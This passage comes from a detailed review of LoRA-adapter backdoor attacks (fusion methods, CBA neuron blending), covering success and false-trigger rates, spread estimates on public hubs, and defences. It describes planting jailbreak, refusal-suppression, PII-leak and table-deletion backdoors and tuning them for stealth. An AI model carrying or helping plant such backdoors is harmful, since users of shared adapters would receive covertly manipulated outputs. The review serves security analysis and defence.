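Liu and colleagues tested the third and larger model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, only on MedQA and MBPP. Feed-forward-only fusion failed almost completely with task adapters that changed only attention. Across four such layouts, both tasks and both trigger arrangements, the success rate never exceeded 1.51 per cent, compared with about 98 per cent for full-layout task adapters.

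These results are in the appendix, but the text does not discuss them. It describes the Qwen findings as consistent with the main results and focuses on the variant, which succeeded about 98 per cent of the time on average.

If the failure is real, it undermines both explanations of why the method works. The backdoor disappeared when it was in the feed-forward part and did not overlap with the task adapter, but it worked when the two overlapped.

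An error seems more likely. For QKVO adapters, the variant should again be the same operation as feed-forward-only fusion, and on Llama the two have identical scores. On Qwen, with combined triggers, both had a coding accuracy of 55.07, but one had a success rate of 1.17 per cent and the other 98.99. In all 16 failed cases, accuracy also stayed within about 0.6 points of the original task adapter's, as expected if the software had left out the backdoor adapter or failed to apply it. Until someone repeats the experiment, the Qwen results are poor evidence for or against feed-forward-only fusion.

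Same-module fusion did work on Qwen, with average success rates between 94 and 98 per cent across both tasks and both trigger arrangements. Coding accuracy was 54.44 with combined triggers, close to the original 56.16, but only 32.75 with single triggers.

Liu and colleagues also compare their variant with FUSION on this model in two tables. Both captions name MBPP, but the text describes one table for MBPP and one for MedQA. The nearly tied scores in one table, 71.46 and 71.48, match the appendix's MedQA results, so the other table is the one for MBPP. In that table, the variant scored 53.09 and FUSION scored 38.14.

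### Jailbreaks without a baseline

An average over three backdoors can hide large differences between them. These are the average success rates for commonsense adapters on Llama, calculated from the detailed results:

| Backdoor | Same-module fusion | FUSION | Feed-forward-only fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 100.00 | 98.79 | 98.38 |
| Insult | 30.90 | 83.30 | 93.80 |
| Refusal | 35.10 | 86.50 | 95.30 |

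Feed-forward-only fusion did well with all three backdoors. Much of same-module fusion's average came from the jailbreak backdoor, which worked every time. With QK adapters, the insult and refusal backdoors each worked only 1 per cent of the time.

The jailbreak backdoor may be that much easier to preserve, or the model may have undergone safety alignment drift, a general loss of refusals that would produce the same figures. Training on harmless commonsense data might have been enough to cause this drift. Liu and colleagues do not report how often the model complied with the test requests before fusion.

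The Mistral results add to this suspicion. With full-layout commonsense adapters, FUSION averaged a success rate of exactly 33.33 per cent in both trigger arrangements. The simplest explanation is that one of the three backdoors succeeded every time and the other two never did. If that one was the jailbreak, as seems likely from the Llama results, then the fusion had probably erased the backdoors, and Mistral was complying with harmful requests anyway.

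In Qwen's failed cases, by contrast, the success rate averaged over all three backdoors was at most 1.51 per cent, so the jailbreak rate was at most about 4.5 per cent. The task adapters had evidently left Qwen's refusals intact, so the much higher success rates from same-module fusion were a real change in its behaviour.

Liu and colleagues tested inputs with only part of a trigger and found average false trigger rates of 4.2 per cent for the insult backdoor and 3.6 per cent for the refusal backdoor. They give no rate for the jailbreak backdoor, where it was most needed to show whether a jailbreak depended on its trigger.

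Even the 3.6 per cent is hard to reconcile with the QK result. If the average over five layouts is 3.6 per cent, the rate for any one of them is at most 18 per cent, but the refusal backdoor lowered the QK adapter's accuracy by 29 points. If refusals caused most of that loss, the backdoor must have activated more often on benchmark questions than on the prompts in the false trigger test. A low false trigger rate on one kind of input therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate on another.

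### The 2026 re-run

Li and colleagues repeated feed-forward-only fusion in their May 2026 survey, using the jailbreak backdoor, both trigger arrangements and two smaller models. They did report refusal rates before fusion. On Qwen3-4B-Instruct, refusals fell from 98 or 99 per cent to 9 or 10 per cent. This is much stronger evidence that the attack works than the high success rate on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which rarely refused even before fusion.

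The fused adapters also lost little accuracy. On BoolQ, a set of 3,270 yes-or-no questions, Qwen's score fell from 73.43 to about 72.4, and Llama's fell by less than 0.3 points. However, Li and colleagues first trained the backdoor adapter on the same commonsense data as the task adapter, and then on the jailbreak data. An attacker following the original LoRATK method would skip the first step, because the method is meant to use one backdoor adapter that has not been trained on the task. The re-run therefore shows that the two adapters can work together when both were trained on the same task, which is an easier test.

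The Llama baseline is oddly low, because the same model refused 74 and 82 per cent of harmful requests before any attack in other experiments in the survey. Li and colleagues attribute the low figure to weak safety training, but that can't fully explain it if the model refused so often elsewhere. The test requests may have differed in some important way, or the baseline may include the commonsense adapter, whose training could have weakened Llama's refusals but not Qwen's.

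The Qwen result is the best evidence so far that feed-forward-only fusion can change how a well-defended model responds to harmful requests. It is not clear evidence of a working backdoor, because Li and colleagues do not report how often the fused model refuses requests without the trigger. A model that had lost its safety training altogether would show the same drop from 98 to 10 per cent.

Their other experiments show that both outcomes are possible. When they gave the same Qwen model a jailbreak backdoor by ordinary training, it still refused every harmful request that lacked the trigger. When they trained it to run malicious system commands, it did so on every input, with or without the trigger. They define a measure for this problem and use it in both experiments, but not in the fusion test. Running the same 99 requests through the fused model without the trigger would have shown whether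 it had a backdoor or a general loss of safety.

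## Plain addition and neuron-by-neuron weighting on public adapters

In the LoRATK study, Liu and colleagues trained their own task adapters, and FUSION's partners were all general chat models. A real attacker would more likely start with someone else's adapter for a narrow task, trained on unreleased data. Chen and colleagues tested this case in a paper at NDSS 2026. Plain addition did badly on their four main adapters. Their own method, Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack (CBA), made the backdoor far more reliable, but it requires a new backdoor adapter for every target. On two of the four adapters, the backdoor also activated on about a third of the inputs that should not have triggered it.

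### How CBA blends two adapters

This attacker usually doesn't have the adapter's training data. Chen and colleagues found that only 35 of 311 public adapters had fully public training data. CBA therefore has another language model write plausible inputs for the adapter's task and records the adapter's answers. The attacker adds the backdoor to some of these examples and trains a backdoor adapter on the mixture.

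In CBA, the attacker first merges the task adapter into the base model, then trains the backdoor adapter on top of the merged model, so the backdoor adapter adjusts to the task adapter's changes during training. In FUSION and LoRATK, the attacker trains the backdoor adapter on the base model alone and combines it with the task adapter only afterward.

The trained adapter is over-poisoned, so it often misbehaves without its trigger. "Over-poisoned" here means heavily poisoned in general, though Dong and colleagues get the effect with a special loss. CBA then blends the trained adapter with the original task adapter, using less of the backdoor where it would most harm the task adapter's performance.

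The blending works on the r numbers that an adapter of rank r computes between its two small matrices. Chen and colleagues call these inline neurons, and each has its own row of A and column of B. To find out which ones matter, CBA rescales one neuron of the task adapter at a time and measures how far the model's output scores move on task inputs. It ranks the neurons in each module by this effect, with the most important first, and combines the weights for neuron i as follows:

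Wᵢ = (a − b·rankᵢ)Cᵢ + (1 − a + b·rankᵢ)Pᵢ

C is the clean task adapter and P is the poisoned one. The number a sets the overall share of the clean adapter, and b sets how quickly that share falls as neurons become less important. The two merge weights always add up to one:

(a − b·rankᵢ) + (1 − a + b·rankᵢ) = 1

Suppose, for illustration, that a is 0.8 and b is 0.1. The most important neuron then gets 0.7 of the clean adapter and 0.3 of the poisoned one, while the fourth most important gets 0.4 and 0.6. Full addition would give both adapters a weight of 1 at every neuron. In CBA, raising the backdoor adapter's weight always lowers the weight of the task adapter competing with it.

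CBA only approximates the weighted sum in its formula. The blended adapter keeps the original's rank so that it looks the same from outside, but an exact weighted sum would generally have a higher rank. CBA must therefore mix the adapters' small matrices directly, which creates cross-terms.

The ranking also covers only the task adapter. Neuron 5 of the backdoor adapter has no natural connection to neuron 5 of the task adapter, so a neuron that matters little to the task may be paired with one that is either vital or useless to the backdoor. The formula is designed to protect the task, but how well it preserves the backdoor depends partly on chance.

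### Results on four public adapters

The four adapters do quite different jobs:

- SafetyLLM judges whether a chatbot's reply is safe. Its backdoor makes it label harmful replies as safe.
- AlpacaLlama is a general chatbot. Its backdoor produces negative descriptions of Joe Biden.
- PII-Masker replaces names, addresses and other personal details with placeholders. Its backdoor leaves them visible.
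- ChatDoctor answers patients' questions. Its backdoor recommends a particular brand of medicine when the question involves a basketball player.

SafetyLLM and PII-Masker use a fixed sentence as the trigger, and the other two use a topic. AlpacaLlama changes the attention and feed-forward matrices, while the other three change only Q and V.

The table's last two columns give the attack success rate and the false trigger rate. All figures are percentages except the chatbot and medical scores, which are out of 100.

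| Adapter | Task score, clean | Task score, plain fusion | Task score, CBA | Backdoor, plain fusion | Backdoor, CBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyLLM | 93.10 | 88.51 | 95.40 | 54.73 / 19.59 | 82.43 / 6.76 |
| AlpacaLlama | 82.97 | 80.98 | 81.56 | 63.95 / 38.58 | 78.17 / 34.52 |
| PII-Masker | 95.66 | 96.05 | 96.25 | 30.75 / 2.52 | 76.59 / 18.18 |
| ChatDoctor | 64.89 | 62.75 | 64.31 | 21.13 / 8.92 | 67.14 / 33.80 |

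CBA had a higher success rate than plain fusion on every adapter, by 14 to 46 points. The two methods had similar task scores except on SafetyLLM. The published SafetyLLM scores are consistent with a 261-item test on which the clean adapter got 243 right, plain fusion 231 and CBA 249.

Chen and colleagues attribute CBA's occasional wins over the clean adapter to the blend amplifying the neurons that matter to the task. But the clean adapter's weight never exceeds a, so the formula amplifies nothing unless a is above one. The synthetic data is a more likely source of any real improvement. Clean adapters trained on that data alone scored 95.79 on SafetyLLM's task and 96.25 on PII-Masker's, both higher than the original adapters' scores. Chance may also account for some of the improvement, since six extra correct answers out of 261 is not many.

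### Is it the best trade-off?

Chen and colleagues say that CBA consistently achieves the best trade-off between success and stealth. This is clearly true for SafetyLLM when CBA is compared with plain fusion. CBA's false trigger rate was 6.76 per cent, but the clean adapter already mislabelled 4.73 per cent of the same inputs as safe. If there were 148 test inputs, as the rates suggest, CBA added three false triggers and plain fusion added 22.

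On AlpacaLlama, CBA was better on both measures, but the difference in false triggers (68 of 197 inputs versus 76) was small and could be due to chance.

CBA's false trigger rate was seven times that of plain fusion on PII-Masker and nearly four times on ChatDoctor. Chen and colleagues dismiss plain fusion on these adapters as meaningless because its success rate was so low. That is fair for ChatDoctor, but a PII-Masker that exposes private details 31 per cent of the time when someone uses the trigger, and rarely otherwise, is still dangerous to install.

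The paper's headline claim, which also appears on the NDSS page, is that CBA cuts false triggers by 50 to 70 per cent compared with baseline methods. This figure refers to two baselines, heavy poisoning from scratch and further training of the target adapter, and doesn't cover plain fusion. Even against those two, the reduction on ChatDoctor was only 41 to 44 per cent.

LogitBias, a second measure of stealth, has the same problem. It is the average increase in the probability of backdoor-related tokens when the trigger is absent, so lower is better. Chen and colleagues write that CBA outperformed all other methods on it, but in their results table plain fusion scored lower on three of the four adapters. On PII-Masker, plain fusion scored 0.03 and CBA scored 0.33.

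One objection is that a weak backdoor activates less often whether or not the trigger is present. Another of the paper's experiments supports this. Chen and colleagues also blended the adapters using one fixed pair of weights for all neurons. At a low backdoor weight, PII-Masker had a success rate of 28.82 per cent and a false trigger rate of 2.18 per cent, almost the same as with plain fusion. ChatDoctor's rates at a low weight were 27.71 and 10.33 per cent, also close to its plain-fusion results. So on these two adapters, plain fusion was probably no more selective than CBA's backdoor would have been at the same strength.

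CBA's own false activation rates still make it hard to call stealthy. AlpacaLlama and ChatDoctor each misfired on about one input in three. If a user's questions resemble the test inputs and set off the backdoor independently of one another, five ordinary questions would produce at least one false activation nearly 90 per cent of the time. A user might overlook one sour answer from a chatbot more easily than a medical assistant that keeps recommending the same brand.

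Rare triggers make this worse. Suppose one medical question in a hundred involves a basketball player. Out of 10,000 questions, CBA's ChatDoctor would recommend the brand in 67 of the 100 that involve a basketball player and in about 3,350 of the other 9,900. It would behave more like an adapter that advertises a medicine than one with a hidden backdoor.

The sentence-triggered adapters may look worse in these tests than they would in use. According to the paper's appendix, some of their false-trigger inputs contain part of the trigger sentence, which ordinary users would seldom type. For the topic triggers, Chen and colleagues replaced the topic with an unrelated one, so partial overlap with the trigger doesn't explain the rates of one in three.

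### False triggers before and after blending

Dong and colleagues expected fusion to dilute an over-poisoned adapter's false activations while leaving the real ones mostly intact, but they didn't publish false trigger rates from before fusion. Chen and colleagues measured both kinds of activation, because they also tested each backdoor adapter on top of its target without blending.

The comparison includes two more public adapters. RussianPanorama generates satirical news in Russian, and its backdoor produces a statement that a story is fake. Text2SQL turns questions into database commands, and its backdoor produces a command that deletes a table. Each cell gives the success rate, then the false trigger rate, in per cent.

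| Adapter | Before blending | After blending |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyLLM | 92.57 / 17.56 | 82.43 / 6.76 |
| AlpacaLlama | 89.85 / 65.99 | 78.17 / 34.52 |
| PII-Masker | 82.01 / 33.08 | 76.59 / 18.18 |
| ChatDoctor | 76.06 / 42.72 | 67.14 / 33.80 |
| RussianPanorama | 100.00 / 71.88 | 94.01 / 13.82 |
| Text2SQL | 96.31 / 64.05 | 94.47 / 25.81 |

On all six adapters, blending removed a larger share of the false activations than of the real ones, which is the best evidence so far for the idea behind over-poisoning. RussianPanorama lost 6 per cent of its real activations and 81 per cent of its false ones. ChatDoctor was the weakest case, losing 12 per cent and 21 per cent respectively.

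The table doesn't establish why this happens. An over-poisoned backdoor's extra strength on triggered inputs would explain it, whether or not the competition takes place in attention. CBA also reduces the backdoor's weight, which full addition does not, so the table is not direct evidence that FUSION's version of the dilution works.

Both new adapters remained useful by the paper's measures. Text2SQL produced valid commands 93.09 per cent of the time after the attack, down from 93.55 before it. RussianPanorama's perplexity improved from 2.334 to 2.172 (lower is better). These are fairly weak tests of what people would download the adapters for, because a valid database command can still answer the wrong question, and a model with low perplexity can still write satire that isn't funny.

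Even the reduced false trigger rate would be a serious problem for Text2SQL. Users would soon remove a tool that tried to delete a table in close to a quarter of ordinary requests, although this test also used partial triggers, so its rate may not match the rate on ordinary requests. Chen and colleagues did not report plain fusion on either of the two extra adapters, so we can't use those adapters to compare the methods.

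### What the neuron ranking adds

CBA differs from plain fusion in at least two ways: it trains the backdoor adapter on top of the target, and it weights the neurons individually. The experiment with one fixed pair of weights helps separate their effects because it keeps the training but drops the individual weighting. This table compares CBA with the fixed blend that had the closest success rate, which was also the blend with the highest backdoor weight.

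| Adapter | Same weights for every neuron | CBA |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyLLM | 83.11 / 9.46 | 82.43 / 6.76 |
| AlpacaLlama | 79.69 / 41.62 | 78.17 / 34.52 |
| PII-Masker | 76.98 / 31.92 | 76.59 / 18.18 |
| ChatDoctor | 67.61 / 39.91 | 67.14 / 33.80 |

The success rates are nearly equal, and CBA has fewer false triggers in every case. The gap is large only on PII-Masker, where the ranking removed more than 40 per cent of the false triggers. On SafetyLLM the gap is 4 inputs out of 148. On AlpacaLlama and ChatDoctor it is 14 and 13 inputs out of about 200, and either difference alone could be chance. The consistent direction suggests a real but modest benefit.

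The ranking therefore accounts for little of CBA's advantage in success over plain fusion, because the simple blend achieves nearly the same gain. The special training seems to matter more, at least on some adapters. When Chen and colleagues kept the ranking but used a backdoor adapter trained from scratch on the base model, success on SafetyLLM fell from 82.43 to 45.95 per cent, and false triggers rose from 6.76 to 12.16 per cent.

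On ChatDoctor, by contrast, the adapter trained from scratch had a success rate of 66.19 per cent after the blend, almost the same as CBA's 67.14, with a false trigger rate of 41.31. Plain fusion reached only 21.13. So a backdoor adapter trained without its target adapter can still work on ChatDoctor if the blend is suitable. This suggests that plain fusion failed there because of its merge weights or the data its adapter was trained on.

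### What the attacker gives up

Fusion was attractive because one training run could serve many adapters. CBA loses this advantage entirely. A backdoor adapter trained on top of ChatDoctor learns to correct ChatDoctor, using examples of ChatDoctor's task, so there is no reason to expect it to suit PII-Masker. Each target would need its own synthetic dataset, training run and ranking.

These steps require fairly modest resources. The datasets ranged from 330 examples for SafetyLLM to 2,517 for RussianPanorama, and AlpacaLlama's was about 3 per cent the size of the original Alpaca dataset. Chen and colleagues used one graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and paid for calls to commercial language models.

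Ranking the neurons takes the most time. AlpacaLlama has 3,584 inline neurons, and the method tests each one separately on every sample input. With 100 inputs and one rescaling per neuron, this requires 358,400 runs of the model, and the published procedure tries several rescalings. On most of these adapters, an attacker who skipped the ranking and used the same weights for every neuron would do almost as well.

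In return, CBA lets the attacker change the balance after training by adjusting a and b. Reversing the ranking, so that the most important neurons receive the most poison, raised success to 86 to 96 per cent on the four main adapters, but it also raised the false trigger rate to at least 60 per cent on three of them. Chen and colleagues also report that existing defences had trouble detecting CBA's backdoors.

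CBA still has an advantage over training the target adapter further on the same kind of data, which also takes one run per adapter. Further training gave ChatDoctor a success rate of 64.32 per cent and a false trigger rate of 60.09 per cent. For PII-Masker, the rates were 83.56 and 60.93 per cent. CBA had roughly half as many false triggers on ChatDoctor and less than a third as many on PII-Masker. It is best seen as a more careful version of this slower method. Comparing CBA with plain fusion means comparing a method fitted to each target with one meant to work without any fitting.

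### Why plain fusion did so much worse here

Dong and colleagues' over-poisoned adapters succeeded at least about 80 per cent of the time with every partner, while plain fusion succeeded 21 to 64 per cent of the time here. This gap needs explaining because Chen and colleagues name Dong and colleagues' work as the source of the plain-fusion baseline.

Topic triggers do not seem to explain the weak results, even though FUSION's main tests used a fixed phrase. Under plain fusion, the two adapters with topic triggers averaged 42.5 per cent, and the two with sentence triggers averaged 42.7. The best result came from a topic trigger, on AlpacaLlama.

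Task narrowness fits the pattern better. AlpacaLlama is the only general chatbot of the four and the closest to FUSION's original partners. A narrow adapter's task may also conflict directly with its backdoor. FUSION's target was an extra sentence that could fit into a normal answer, whereas PII-Masker's backdoor has to stop the adapter from doing its only task. But such a conflict doesn't explain why ChatDoctor had the lowest success rate, since a brand recommendation fits easily into medical advice.

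AlpacaLlama also differs from the others in its target modules, so these results can't separate the effect of the task from the effect of the module layout. Dong and colleagues trained backdoor adapters on all the linear layers. CBA requires a backdoor adapter to have the same layout as its target. If the plain-fusion baseline followed that rule, three of its four backdoors were confined to Q and V, the same modules the task adapter changes. LoRATK's results suggest that this can matter a great deal. With commonsense adapters on Q and V, feed-forward-only fusion did far better than same-module fusion. Chen and colleagues did not test feed-forward-only fusion, which would have been a much stronger baseline for CBA.

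There is also serious doubt that the baseline was FUSION. The paper describes training an adapter on a poisoned dataset and adding its parameters to those of the clean adapter, but it does not mention the special loss that is central to Dong and colleagues' method. Dong and colleagues had already shown that ordinary backdoor adapters survive fusion poorly, especially on the 7B model. If the new baseline left out the special loss, its weak results agree with theirs.

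It is also unclear what data the fusion baseline was trained on. Dong and colleagues used 9,846 general conversations, while CBA's synthetic sets for these four adapters contain at most 1,520 examples. If the baseline used the synthetic sets, it had far fewer examples than Dong and colleagues used. If it used unrelated data, it lacked the task-related training that CBA had. Dong and colleagues also tuned the length of training by hand to limit over-poisoning, and the baseline's description includes no similar step.

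The merge weights could matter even more. The paper does not report them for plain fusion, or whether the addition created cross-terms. In the blends that each used one fixed pair of weights, moving from the lowest backdoor weight to the highest raised SafetyLLM's success rate from 15.54 to 83.11 per cent and PII-Masker's from 28.82 to 76.98 per cent, with the same two adapters in each case. The choice of weights could therefore explain the entire gap between plain fusion and CBA. The test is good evidence that a simple addition can fail on public adapters, but it will be poor evidence that FUSION fails on them until someone repeats it with the original loss and several merge weights.

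## How far one trained backdoor could spread

The full title of the LoRATK paper includes the phrase "LoRA Once, Backdoor Everywhere", and Liu and colleagues think fusion is dangerous mainly because each copy takes little effort to make. They argue that a few good malicious adapters would be unlikely to infect many people, because users want adapters for so many different purposes. Plain fusion's weak results on public adapters suggest that "everywhere" is too strong. But an attacker does not need every copy to work, so the danger depends on how many working copies the attacker can make from one backdoor adapter and how many people would use them.

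### The work per copy

Suppose an attacker wants backdoored adapters for N tasks, all on the same base model.

| Route | Task datasets | Training runs | Additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on mixed data | N | N | 0 |
| Further training of existing adapters | 0 | N | 0 |
| Fusion with one backdoor adapter | 0 | 1 | N |
| CBA | N (synthetic) | N | N |

The fusion row assumes that one backdoor adapter works for every layout, as in feed-forward-only fusion. Same-module fusion needed five backdoor adapters in the LoRATK experiments, but that number does not grow with N. Replacing fixed replies with varied ones costs less than a dollar, according to Liu and colleagues, and the attacker pays this only once.

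These counts leave out the work of checking that each copy is still useful and that its backdoor still responds. If one training run takes time b, one addition takes m and one check takes c, the totals are:

Further training: N(b + c)

Fusion: b + N(m + c)

In an invented example, a training run takes 60 minutes, an addition takes 1 minute and a check takes 30 minutes. For 100 tasks without checks, further training takes 100 hours and fusion takes less than three. With checks, the totals are 150 hours and about 53, which reduces fusion's speed advantage from about 37 times to less than three times. Making more copies barely helps, because the ratio can't exceed 90/31, or about 2.9, unless the checks become faster.

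An attacker would find it hard to avoid these checks. The LoRATK results and the best merge weights both varied by task and layout, so some copies would need several tests. Public benchmarks make these tests easy to automate for medicine or coding. But an adapter that imitates an obscure fictional character has no ready-made benchmark, and Liu and colleagues cite the endless variety of characters as a reason for mass production. The attacker could skip the checks and accept some failures, but a copy that performs worse than the base model would attract few users.

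Fusion saves more time than money, because training an adapter is already cheap. Dong and colleagues made a backdoored adapter for a 33-billion-parameter model with a single consumer graphics card.

### How many adapters there are to copy

On 8 May 2025, Liu and colleagues counted the adapters shared on Hugging Face for four popular base models. They also read the configuration files to see which modules the adapters changed.

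| Base model | LoRA adapters | Full layout | QV | QKVO | QKV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1,836 | 369 | 1,299 | 159 | 10 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 896 | 555 | 221 | 94 | 8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 783 | 495 | 173 | 71 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 796 | 558 | 138 | 45 | 48 |

(The four layouts for Llama-2-7B add up to 1,837, one more than the total, so one of those counts must be slightly off.)

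The four totals add up to 4,311. A backdoor adapter fits only one base model, but this does little to limit an attacker because so many adapters share the same few models. An attacker could train a backdoor adapter for each model in the table in four training runs.

More recent counts are similar. In *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, Kliukovkin (2026) examined 7,051 public LoRA adapters for seven base models in November 2026, or about 1,000 per model. Aharon and colleagues mention another 2026 project that reused about 1,000 adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared with the 796 that Liu and colleagues had counted. The whole hub is far larger. In *State of Open Source on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face (2026) reported that it grew to 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025.

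Kliukovkin found that 75.4 per cent of the adapters changed all the attention and feed-forward matrices, while 9.5 per cent changed only Q and V. In the May 2025 counts, those two layouts were almost equally common, mainly because of Llama-2-7B. The surveys cover different sets of models, so the difference may not be a trend. Feed-forward-only fusion avoids overlap only when the task adapter doesn't change the feed-forward matrices. If three quarters of shared adapters have the full layout, the backdoor and task adapters will usually overlap.

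Most of these adapters come without usable training data, so an attacker cannot retrain them on a poisoned version of it. In a survey of 311 adapters, Chen and colleagues found that 221 had fully private training data and another 55 used modified public datasets whose processing code had not been released by the adapters' creators. Together these make up about 89 per cent of the sample. The paper's introduction describes the 89 per cent as including adapters trained directly on public datasets, but the detailed counts in the appendix do not support this. Fusion needs only the adapter's weights, so keeping the training data private does not protect against it.

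### How many are worth copying

The raw counts probably overstate the supply. Aharon and colleagues checked the base model and weight changes of 80 randomly sampled public adapters, and only six passed for the base model they declared. Two thirds of the adapters that would load had a base-model mismatch.

With a sample this small, the true pass rate could be from about 3 to 15 per cent. That rate also doesn't directly give the number of possible targets, since an attacker could work out which model an adapter really belongs to and train a backdoor for that model. But someone who added a backdoor to every adapter listed for a model would produce many unusable adapters.

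Small version differences can make a merge much worse. One adapter was listed for Llama-3.1 but had been trained on Llama-3. When Aharon and colleagues included it in a merge, the loss on a school maths test rose from 9.2 to 21.7 points. Another adapter, advertised for coding, changed the weights so little that the model behaved as though it weren't there.

Even adapters that passed were often of little use. Aharon and colleagues ran six tests of individual adapters on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found a clear improvement in only one, of one point on a maths benchmark. In three, the adapter scored lower than the base model alone. The attack relies on offering people something better than what they already have, so an attacker would need to check the originals as well as the copies.

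### What the laboratory tests cover

No published experiment has come close to using one backdoor adapter on hundreds of task adapters. The LoRATK study used feed-forward-only fusion to combine each backdoor with 15 task adapters for Llama, and Dong and colleagues combined each over-poisoned adapter with only four others. These tests show that an attacker can reuse a backdoor adapter, but they give little evidence of how often it would work on randomly chosen public task adapters.

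Chen and colleagues are sceptical of what they call "Train Once, Attack Everywhere" because, they say, it assumes access to shared datasets and similar tasks across the target models. This objection is reasonable for FUSION, whose backdoor data and partners all came from general chat, but weaker for the LoRATK study, which used backdoor adapters trained without any task data. Chen and colleagues have better evidence in the low success rates of plain fusion on their four main public adapters, although better merge weights might have raised those rates.

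### From copies to affected users

A backdoored adapter harms nobody until someone runs it and enters the trigger. The number of people affected is roughly:

copies × users per copy × share of users who enter the trigger × attack success rate

Suppose an attacker releases 100 copies, each copy gets 50 users, 1 per cent of those users ever enter the trigger, and the backdoor works 95 per cent of the time. The backdoor would then affect about 48 people. The experiments measured the success rate and showed that making copies is feasible. The number of users per copy and the share who enter the trigger are guesses, and the estimate depends on them just as much.

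Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, and simplify the attacker's goal to making many adapters that are both useful and backdoored. They defend the assumption about downloads on the grounds that adapters are small, popular software makes them easy to swap, and no central authority vouches for them. They also mention role-playing communities, some semi-private, where people share adapters for particular characters. Counts from Hugging Face would exclude much of that activity.

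These are good reasons to think that people try adapters from strangers, but not that they would choose the attacker's copy over the original. Liu and colleagues compare a backdoored adapter with the base model, but the harmless adapter that the attacker copied is usually available too. In their averages for Llama, feed-forward-only fusion always made the task adapter less accurate, so an informed user would prefer the original. The attacker would have to rely on promotion or on users not comparing the two.

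Downloads are also very uneven. In Kliukovkin's census, 1 per cent of the adapters received 30 per cent of the downloads, so an adapter in that group averaged about 42 times as many downloads as one outside it. Kliukovkin also cites a snapshot of 156,438 repositories in which the top tenth received 94.2 per cent of downloads. This weakens the argument that an attacker needs many copies, because a single popular adapter could reach more people than dozens of obscure ones. The slower methods, which can produce a better adapter, might suit an attacker who wants one popular adapter. But nobody can reliably predict which adapter will become popular, so releasing many copies gives the attacker more chances.

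Download figures do not measure how much people use an adapter. Kliukovkin found no public record of language model requests that lists the adapter used for each one. Many people also run adapters on their own computers, where no outside service receives the requests.

There is even less evidence that users would enter a trigger. Liu and colleagues justify assuming they would by citing earlier work in which almost any reasonable phrase could serve as one. That work shows that an attacker has many phrases to choose from, but not that users will type the chosen one. One of the triggers in the LoRATK experiments was an invented word that an ordinary user would have no reason to enter. The researchers inserted the triggers themselves, so the success rates describe what happens after a trigger appears and don't measure how often one would appear.

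A common phrase or topic used as a trigger would affect more people, but they would also be more likely to notice and report it. Reusing one backdoor increases this risk for the attacker because every copy has the same trigger, so one detailed complaint could lead people to test other adapters for it.

### Whether anyone has done it

Dong and colleagues disclosed their findings to Hugging Face, which acknowledged them. On its recommendation, they searched the projects reported on huntr, a platform that pays people for finding security flaws in AI software, and found no reports of Trojan adapters (their term for backdoored ones). The search covered existing reports, not the adapters on the hub. It took place before the final paper appeared in February 2025, so it does not cover the period since then.

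A single web search in late 2026 found no confirmed case of a trained backdoor in a publicly shared adapter. It did not cover news archives or the hubs' security reports, so it could easily have missed one.

A different kind of attack has used the LoRA name. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes a Hugging Face upload that contained two files named as LoRA weights. Opening them with an unsafe loading method ran hidden commands that collected information about the computer, read system files and connected to outside servers. The hub had flagged the upload as unsafe, but anyone could still download it when Ali reported it on 5 May 2026. The name suggested a test, but Ali judged the behaviour consistent with a real attack.

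This was ordinary malware, which did its damage when the file was opened, whatever the user later typed. A trained backdoor runs no code and changes only the text the model produces. Ali found the malware by watching what the computer did as it loaded the files, which would not detect a trained backdoor in a well-formed adapter. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that none exist.

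It may also reflect what attackers want. Someone who wants passwords or control of a computer has little reason to train a backdoor and wait for a trigger when a malicious file can act immediately. A trained backdoor makes more sense for someone who wants to influence what a model recommends or how it describes a person, and users might never realise anything was wrong.

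## Detecting and removing a fused backdoor

Someone who downloads a suspicious adapter usually has the file, the base model and a description of the task, but not the trigger. Most defences try to work without the trigger, with mixed results. Researchers have tested most of these defences on adapters that learned their backdoor during training, so there is little direct evidence of how well they work on fused ones.

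### When the defender knows the trigger

In *LoRA-as-an-Attack!*, Liu and colleagues assumed that the defender already knew the trigger. They had GPT-3.5 write normal answers about the trigger topic, trained a defensive adapter on them, and added it to an infected maths adapter. The share of answers mentioning Amazon fell from 92.5 to 75 per cent. For the sentiment backdoor, the positive rate rose from 31.79 to 47.95 per cent, compared with 76.21 per cent for the clean adapter. Doubling the training data weakened both backdoors further but eliminated neither. The maths scores barely changed.

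The starting rates match those of the adapters that Liu and colleagues had trained further on poisoned examples, not those of the fused adapters. The defence was therefore probably not tested on a fused backdoor, although it uses fusion itself.

The smaller defensive adapter also did little more than an unrelated adapter. Merging an infected maths adapter with a clean coding adapter gave an injection rate of 80 per cent and a positive rate of 45.38. If the injection test had 40 questions, the defensive adapter prevented only two more mentions of Amazon than the coding adapter. Much of its effect may have come from adding any second adapter, at least before the extra data was added.

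A defender who knows the trigger can also just test the adapter and delete it if it is backdoored. Repair is worthwhile only if the adapter is hard to replace.

### When the defender knows only what to look for

Dong and colleagues tested a defender who suspects that requests for information set off the backdoor, but doesn't know the exact wording. They asked four language models to write 150 such requests each and ran all 600 through the attacked models. The fused Vicuna models produced the phishing address in 0.67 per cent of answers at 7B and 3.67 per cent at 33B. A rule that flags an adapter when enough of its answers look wrong would need a very low threshold to catch either.

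That standard seems harsh for this backdoor. The 3.67 per cent was 22 answers, all containing the same strange web address, which a defender would probably notice by searching the answers for repeated links. The scan would be much less useful against a backdoor without distinctive wording, such as one that makes descriptions of a politician slightly more negative.

All 22 hits came from requests written by one of the four models, Yi-34B-chat, which had a hit rate of nearly 15 per cent. The result therefore depended heavily on which model wrote the requests. The successful requests shared several phrases, and their meaning was close to the trigger's. A defender could keep those phrases, vary the rest, test again and repeat, getting closer to the trigger each time. This is why Dong and colleagues considered trigger search more promising than their other defences, although they did not carry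 out such a search.

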